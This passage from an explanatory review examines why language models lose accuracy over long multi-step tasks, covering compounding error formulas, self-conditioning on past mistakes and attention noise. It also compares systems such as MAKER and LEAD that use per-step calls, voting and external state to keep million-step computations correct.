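Almost all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested got the first step right nearly every time. But when they answered without reasoning, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns even for the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although all had the same dictionary and plan.

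Sinha and colleagues solve LeCun's formula for task length. A model that must succeed with probability s can handle at most about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is its accuracy on each step. For a 50% chance of success, the limit is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement that looks negligible on a test of single steps can therefore multiply the length of the tasks a model completes.

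Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy on individual turns declined as the run went on. A turn counted as correct if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. To find the cause of the decline, they replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100.

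With an entirely correct history, most of the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, because the text was longer. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But the models, including the largest, made more new errors when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Self-conditioning contradicts the premise that errors are independent, and it makes long tasks harder than that premise implies.

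Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards them for getting the task right, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. Another is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models worked out each new turn without referring to their previous answers. The experiment tested errors in earlier turns, so it doesn't show that a reasoning model is unaffected by an error earlier in the same trace.

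Reasoning also let models do many more steps in one turn. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could not reliably add more than about six numbers from the dictionary. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the pⁿ formula, 2,176 steps correspond to 99.99% accuracy per step and 432 to 99.95%. These models are from 2025. Addition is also an easy case, because a model can add the numbers in any order and combine partial sums.

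### Errors that stay in the trace

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of a model failing to recover from an error. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, answering without reasoning, solved a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi correctly through move 22. At move 23 it put a large disk on a smaller one. It made invalid moves for 40 more steps, and at move 63 its output stated that all the disks had reached the target peg, although the solution takes 127 moves.

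*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested both premises on a 400-step bookkeeping task. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, received one record at a time. It had to number the record, add two integers and report whether the record's code had appeared before. It never misnumbered a record in 20 runs. Errors in copying the code and adding the integers stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step. Errors in recognizing repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, so no single value of p describes a task like this. Part of the rise came from widely spaced repeats, which could only occur late, and part from new codes that the model reported as old.

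Serval then added 10 to one of the model's own record numbers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the correct number came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, May 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each step combines two earlier results, for example S₅ = S₄ / S₂, and the prompt contains the whole procedure. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Accuracy also fell when steps used results from further back.

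This decline is much slower than it would be with a constant error rate per step. An accuracy of 63% over five steps corresponds to 91% per step, which would leave about 0.02% of 95-step procedures correct. But the average combines very different models and operations, and the reliable ones stay accurate on longer procedures. The slow decline is therefore weak evidence of whether any particular model recovers from its errors.

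The study also includes failures unrelated to wrong calculations. The share of responses with an answer in the required format fell by about 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures. Some multiplication problems had results above 10¹⁹⁰, so they tested arithmetic with very large numbers as well as the ability to follow many steps. Models almost never gave a correct answer after first giving a wrong one, but this counts only final answers and excludes any corrections a model may have made in its reasoning before answering.

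Agents, which take many actions using software tools, have similar problems. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude analyze 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover.

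### Noise that builds up in attention

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different formula from pⁿ. Each step of long addition needs only two digits and a carry, so the attention mechanism should ignore the rest of the text. On their account, the mechanism gives small weights to irrelevant tokens, and the resulting deviations add up as the text grows. The model writes a wrong token when the total exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, it writes the right token, which removes the deviation, as Nye and colleagues had hoped scratchpads would do.

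The formula follows from a few assumptions about the largest deviation that occurs during a task. This deviation has q components, roughly one for each wrong token that could plausibly take the place of the right one. Each component follows a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation that grows in proportion to the task's length, c. The accuracy a is the probability that the deviation as a whole stays below the threshold:

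a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Γ is the gamma function, γ is the lower incomplete gamma function, and r measures the noise relative to the threshold. With q = 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table below uses r = 0.0001 and compares the result with that of a constant, independent error rate chosen to give the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Accumulated noise | Independent errors |
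|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 100% | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

With accumulated noise, accuracy stays almost perfect for a while and then drops steeply. On a graph, this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is doing the same thing at every length. For very long tasks the decline slows, and accuracy falls only with the square of the length.

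Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with reasoning, on eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves with ten disks. The prompt gave a rule that uses the binary form of the move's number to determine which disk to move, and random labels on the disks ruled out memorized solutions. Accuracy followed the formula for all three models. The fitted curves fall to 50% at about 37 moves for R1, 69 for Flash and 130 for Pro.

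The formula also fitted multiplication of 7,869 by numbers of increasing length, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they gave Pro a procedure that splits the numbers into lists of digits, its results fitted the formula. That supports their explanation, but the fitted q was 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of possible errors.

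If irrelevant tokens cause the errors, labels that make the relevant ones easier to find should help. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial, with a power of x marking each digit's place. For 34 × 25, the model multiplies 3x + 4 by 2x + 5, gets the coefficients 6, 23 and 20, and then carries to reach 850. By the fitted curves, the length at which Flash's accuracy falls to 50% rose from about 8 digits to 17. Pro reached 12 digits with the ordinary prompt. The new prompt also changed the algorithm and told the model to check its conversions, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

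These tests support the shape of the curve more than the mechanism behind it. Raju and Netrapalli measured final accuracy, not the noise inside the models. They report that pⁿ fits their data poorly, but two versions of their own formula fit about equally well. In one, the variance grows with c². In the other, the deviations from different tokens are uncorrelated, so the variance grows with c. They chose the c² version because its values of q are easier to interpret.

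By contrast, Bie and colleagues found that carrying errors in long addition looked largely like independent random failures. The two findings are compatible if different errors have different causes. In Bie and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model whose addition did not fit the noise formula, made mostly digit-shifting errors. Carrying errors could also be independent of one another within a sum and still become more frequent in longer sums.

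### Collapse of reasoning or accumulated slips

The dispute is partly about what counts as reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues include the reliable execution of logical steps, so in their view a model that knows the Tower of Hanoi algorithm but makes an illegal move at step 50 has failed at reasoning. Sinha and colleagues separate planning from execution and see the same mistake as only a failure of execution. Raju and Netrapalli likewise attribute it to small random errors.

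If small errors cause the collapse, the point of collapse should move a long way as models make fewer of them. The gap between GPT-5 and the other models in Sinha and colleagues' test suggests that it does. Small errors are the better explanation for the Tower of Hanoi, since the models start correctly and the algorithm in the prompt does not help them.

Independent slips alone do not explain the failures on River Crossing. With three pairs, the solution has only 11 moves, yet the models mostly failed, and Claude's first error came as early as move 4. For such slips to bring the success rate below one in 25, a model would have to get more than a quarter of its moves wrong. In one trace with only two pairs, Claude reported a rule violation where there was none. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in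 training.

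## Methods for keeping a long computation correct

The 20-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand mistakes. A system that solves the puzzle therefore has to catch errors as they happen. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that does this and made every move correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small OpenAI model that does not reason before it answers.

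### MAKER: one move per call

An ordinary program runs MAKER and calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a two-part strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and the program copies both into the next prompt. The program discards the rest of the reply, so the prompt never contains a long record of the model's earlier mistakes.

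The program discards any reply that exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks the model again. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were around 90% accurate, compared with roughly 99.9% for shorter ones. The program also rejects a position if one of the 20 disks is missing or appears twice.

Finally, the program collects several replies for each move and accepts an answer once it leads every other answer by k votes. Meyerson and colleagues set k to 3, so the run took more than three million calls.

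They chose the model by estimating the cost of the whole run with each candidate. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors and GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest price per token, but GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest estimated total cost of the proprietary models, by thousands of dollars. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper, but its hosting service was less reliable.

### How voting removes errors

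Suppose a reply is right with probability p, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Take any series of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains some number j of wrong votes and j + k right ones, so it has probability pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. If every vote in the series is swapped, the wrong answer wins instead, with probability (1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏpʲ. The first series is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever the value of j. Every winning series has such a mirror image, so the same ratio holds for the totals. One of the two answers eventually wins, which means that the right one does so with probability

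1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Meyerson and colleagues arrive at the same formula from the gambler's ruin, a classic problem about two players who bet until one of them is broke. For a task of s steps, the chance that every vote goes the right way is this expression raised to the power s. Over the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle, it gives:

| Accuracy of one reply | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
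|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 98% |
| 99% | almost 0% | 34% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

When single replies are 99% accurate, raising the required lead k by one vote cuts the error rate about a hundredfold, so a task a hundred times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. In general, the required k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues aimed for a 95% chance of a perfect run, which k = 3 provides if single replies are right at least 99.6% of the time.

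Voting works much less well on long replies because whole replies have to match, and a long reply is rarely correct throughout. The expected cost of model calls rises exponentially with the number of moves per reply, which is why MAKER uses one move per reply.

### When the same step keeps going wrong

The formula assumes that errors in replies to the same prompt are independent, and the calculation for the whole task also assumes that every step is equally hard. Both assumptions roughly held for this puzzle. When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong both times.

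In the full run, however, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes before the correct answer, moving disk 2, won. In several replies, the model misread the list of disks on one peg, mistook the bottom disk (14) for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. The first two replies for a move were also both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding suspicious replies removed some of these double errors, and Meyerson and colleagues think this may have been critical to the result.

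If the model favors the wrong answer at some step, more votes make that answer more likely to win, and one such step is enough to ruin a million-step run. When each vote is right with probability p = 0.4 and an answer must lead by k votes to win, the right answer wins 23% of the time for k = 3 and less than 2% for k = 10.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit for majority votes. As voters are added, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that some shared cause has pushed their accuracy below one half. Mixing different models does not fully solve the problem, because they share many errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured the correlations between open-weight models from different families. By its calculation, if each model is right 80% of the time, a majority vote would still have between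 21% and 90% of a single model's error rate, even with unlimited voters.

### LEAD: looking a few moves ahead

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap sides. With n checkers on each side, it takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, far fewer than a large Tower of Hanoi needs. The researchers gave the models the solution strategy and asked for one move per call.

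On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the reasoning model o4-mini got no single move wrong more than 8% of the time, so voting can work. On Checkers Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but with 12 or more checkers per side, o4-mini got some moves wrong more than half the time. When it failed, it usually chose the correct move but miscopied the board, leaving one checker out of a long row of identical ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add one. The next call receives only the miscopied board, so it has no record to correct it from. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

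LEAD first samples several independent answers for the next move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting once from the current board and once from the board before it. The program discards any sequence that contradicts a move it has already accepted. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the disputed move, and sampling continues until one answer leads by three votes.

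Starting a reply at an earlier move helps because a move that is hard as the first in a reply can be easy as the third. With 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when its reply started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Writing several moves ahead may also expose a contradiction that the model can then correct.

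The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle, mostly in 50 runs.

| Model | Checkers per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
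| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 always failed the puzzle with 15 checkers per side but almost always solved it with 16, so the length of the task cannot explain the failures. Which moves were hard also varied by model. Qwen3 did better with plain voting than with LEAD on the 14-checker puzzle, so LEAD is not always the better method.

LEAD also uses many tokens. For GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers per side, the initial answers often contained the same mistake, so Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial answers to 70 per move. A solution then took about 43.5 million tokens, compared with 2.1 million for voting alone.

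The voting method in this comparison leaves out MAKER's filter for suspicious replies. On the Tower of Hanoi, that filter rejected positions with a missing disk. Counting the checkers would similarly catch a board with one too few or one too many, and the program could then query the model again. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that filtering can catch systematic errors in general, but for the errors they describe, this check would probably have narrowed the gap. They also suggest giving each checker its own label, but did not test this.

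### Keeping checked results

MAKER and LEAD both build on moves they have already accepted. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when this is safe. In the paper's model, a system generates a result for one step and checks it. If the result passes, the system keeps it and moves on. If the check rejects it, the system tries the step again, up to a fixed number of times.

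Keeping each step that passes a check can take far fewer attempts than starting over after every failure. If a computation has 100 steps and each attempt at a step has a one-half chance of passing, a system that keeps its results needs about two attempts per step, or 200 in all. A system that starts over after every failure needs 100 passes in a row, which happens about once in 10³⁰ runs.

Checking has costs of its own, and it has to be accurate. If the check rejects an attempt with probability ρ, the system allows R attempts per step, and a fraction α of the accepted results are wrong, then the chance of completing N steps correctly is at least

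[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

Allowing more attempts per step lowers ρᴿ, the chance that a step uses up all its attempts without an accepted result. It doesn't change α, the chance that an accepted result is wrong, because a result accepted on the tenth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first. If 1% of accepted results are wrong and nothing later repairs them, a 100-step task succeeds at most 37% of the time, however many retries the system allows. For a 95% chance of success, α must be below about 0.05% for 100 steps, and below about one in 20 million for the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes about a million steps. Voting can reach such low error rates if errors are independent, because requiring a larger lead before accepting an answer makes wrong acceptances rarer.

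In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues had eight reasoning models attempt each arithmetic problem 32 times. The problems were additions and multiplications of numbers with one to ten digits, in base 10 and the less familiar base 7. Every model solved all the base-10 additions at least once, but an average of 40% of the base-7 multiplications remained unsolved after 32 attempts.

Accuracy on the first attempt did not predict how much further attempts would help. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. It solved no base-7 multiplications with seven or more digits, even with 32 attempts. A problem counted as solved if any of the 32 answers was correct, so a real system would still need a way to recognize the right one. The models restarted the problem from the beginning on each attempt, so the experiment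 measures the value of repeated sampling, not of reusing intermediate results.

### Keeping the state in the model's context

In MAKER, a program stores the position of the disks. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the model itself keep track of the computation's current state. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 32-character code called a digest. MD5 starts with four 32-bit numbers and mixes them with the text in 64 rounds. Each round depends on the one before, so the model must carry out all of them to get the digest.

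The model had tools for the arithmetic, but it had to make 196 calls in the right order and copy the four numbers correctly from one call to the next. With the main provider, 34 of 105 runs produced a digest and 21 of these were correct, which is 62% of completed runs and 20% of all runs. The other 71 runs ended without a digest because the model looped or stopped early, or because the researchers aborted a development run. With a second provider, two of 73 runs produced a digest, and both were wrong.

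The result depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context. When Pai and Xian removed it, the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same text into the model's visible messages did not help, which suggests that the model relies on having its reasoning in the format it learned in training. Pai and Xian describe this effect but do not give success rates.

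Most errors came from copying and ordering. The model often put the four numbers in the wrong order after a round, and seven long runs skipped rounds 40 to 47. In another version, a second copy of the model replaced the arithmetic tools, and each operation was settled by a majority vote over three answers. Pai and Xian report that the two copies together could compute a digest, and that the remaining failures came overwhelmingly from the copy that tracked the state.

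This is good evidence that a model can track exact values correctly through almost 200 dependent steps. It does not establish how reliably models do so, because there were only 21 successes, one main model and many unfinished runs.

### Writing a program instead

A model can avoid most of these steps by writing a program and letting a computer run it. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes two early versions of this approach, program-aided language models and Program of Thoughts. In both, the model writes its reasoning as Python code and an interpreter calculates the answer. A very long calculation may need only a short program, as in Lawsen's 15-disk test. The interpreter also doesn't become less accurate as the calculation gets longer.

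The model still has to use the program correctly. In the long-addition tests by Bie and colleagues, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code occasionally made errors because it didn't use the tool or miscopied the tool's output.

Some reasoning models also need training before tools help them. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gave Qwen3 reasoning models access to Python on competition mathematics. The models made almost no tool calls in 400 attempts, and their accuracy fell sharply when the prompt mentioned the tools. After training on reasoning mixed with code, a 30-billion-parameter version scored 99.2% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

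Code is the obvious choice when someone can state the procedure exactly. It helps less when steps require judgment, such as deciding whether two clauses in a contract conflict. Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Tower of Hanoi because they could check every move, but they hope to extend it to less rigid tasks.

### Whose computation is it?

These systems divide the work between model and software in different ways:

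| System | Where the current state is kept | What determines the next step | What carries out the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAKER and LEAD | In a program, which copies it into each prompt | A loop in the program | The model, with votes counted by the program |
| MD5 experiment | In the model's context | The model | Tools, or a second copy of the model |
| Written program | In the interpreter | The code the model wrote | The interpreter |

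On one reading, MAKER shows that language models can execute long algorithms. The program around the model contains no rule for choosing a move, so GPT-4.1 mini chose all 1,048,575 moves. MAKER also resembles the addition scratchpad of Nye and colleagues, in which each line holds everything the model needs to write the next. Unlike the scratchpad, MAKER hides the earlier lines and has the model write each new line several times. Pai and Xian go further and argue that a model can run a long, exact procedure itself if it keeps its reasoning in context.

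On the other reading, the software supplies what a single trace lacks: a reliable memory, a loop that neither skips steps nor stops early, and a way to outvote mistakes. The prompt supplies the algorithm. MAKER's developers largely agree with this explanation of its reliability. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own account of the work, presents reliability as "a systems challenge, not a model-size race" and describes MAKER as executing a known plan. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) also attributes the reliability to combining small steps with voting.

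Even with memory and a loop, a model needs accurate steps or error correction to keep a long computation correct. In *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models*, Podstawski (2026) trained two small models to choose the next action in standard algorithms on networks of 20 to 30 points, while a program kept the state and applied each action. One algorithm finds the lowest-weight set of links that connects all the points. It took about 24 steps per run, with no voting to correct errors. The models chose about 93% of its actions correctly but completed only 21% and 25% of the networks without a mistake.

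The second reading fits MAKER better if the question is what one model can do in one long trace. MAKER does not use such a trace, so its success does not contradict the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues observed. It does refute the stronger claim that errors in individual steps must make any long computation by language models fail. In the multiplication experiment, GPT-4.1 mini did somewhat more of the work, because it also proposed how to split each problem into smaller ones. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

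A transformer can also do without the outside program. Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, reports building a computer inside a transformer. It turns C code into tokens and executes the code for millions of steps within the model's own trace, without calling a tool. But the developers built this mechanism in deliberately, so it is weak evidence of what a language model learns from ordinary training.
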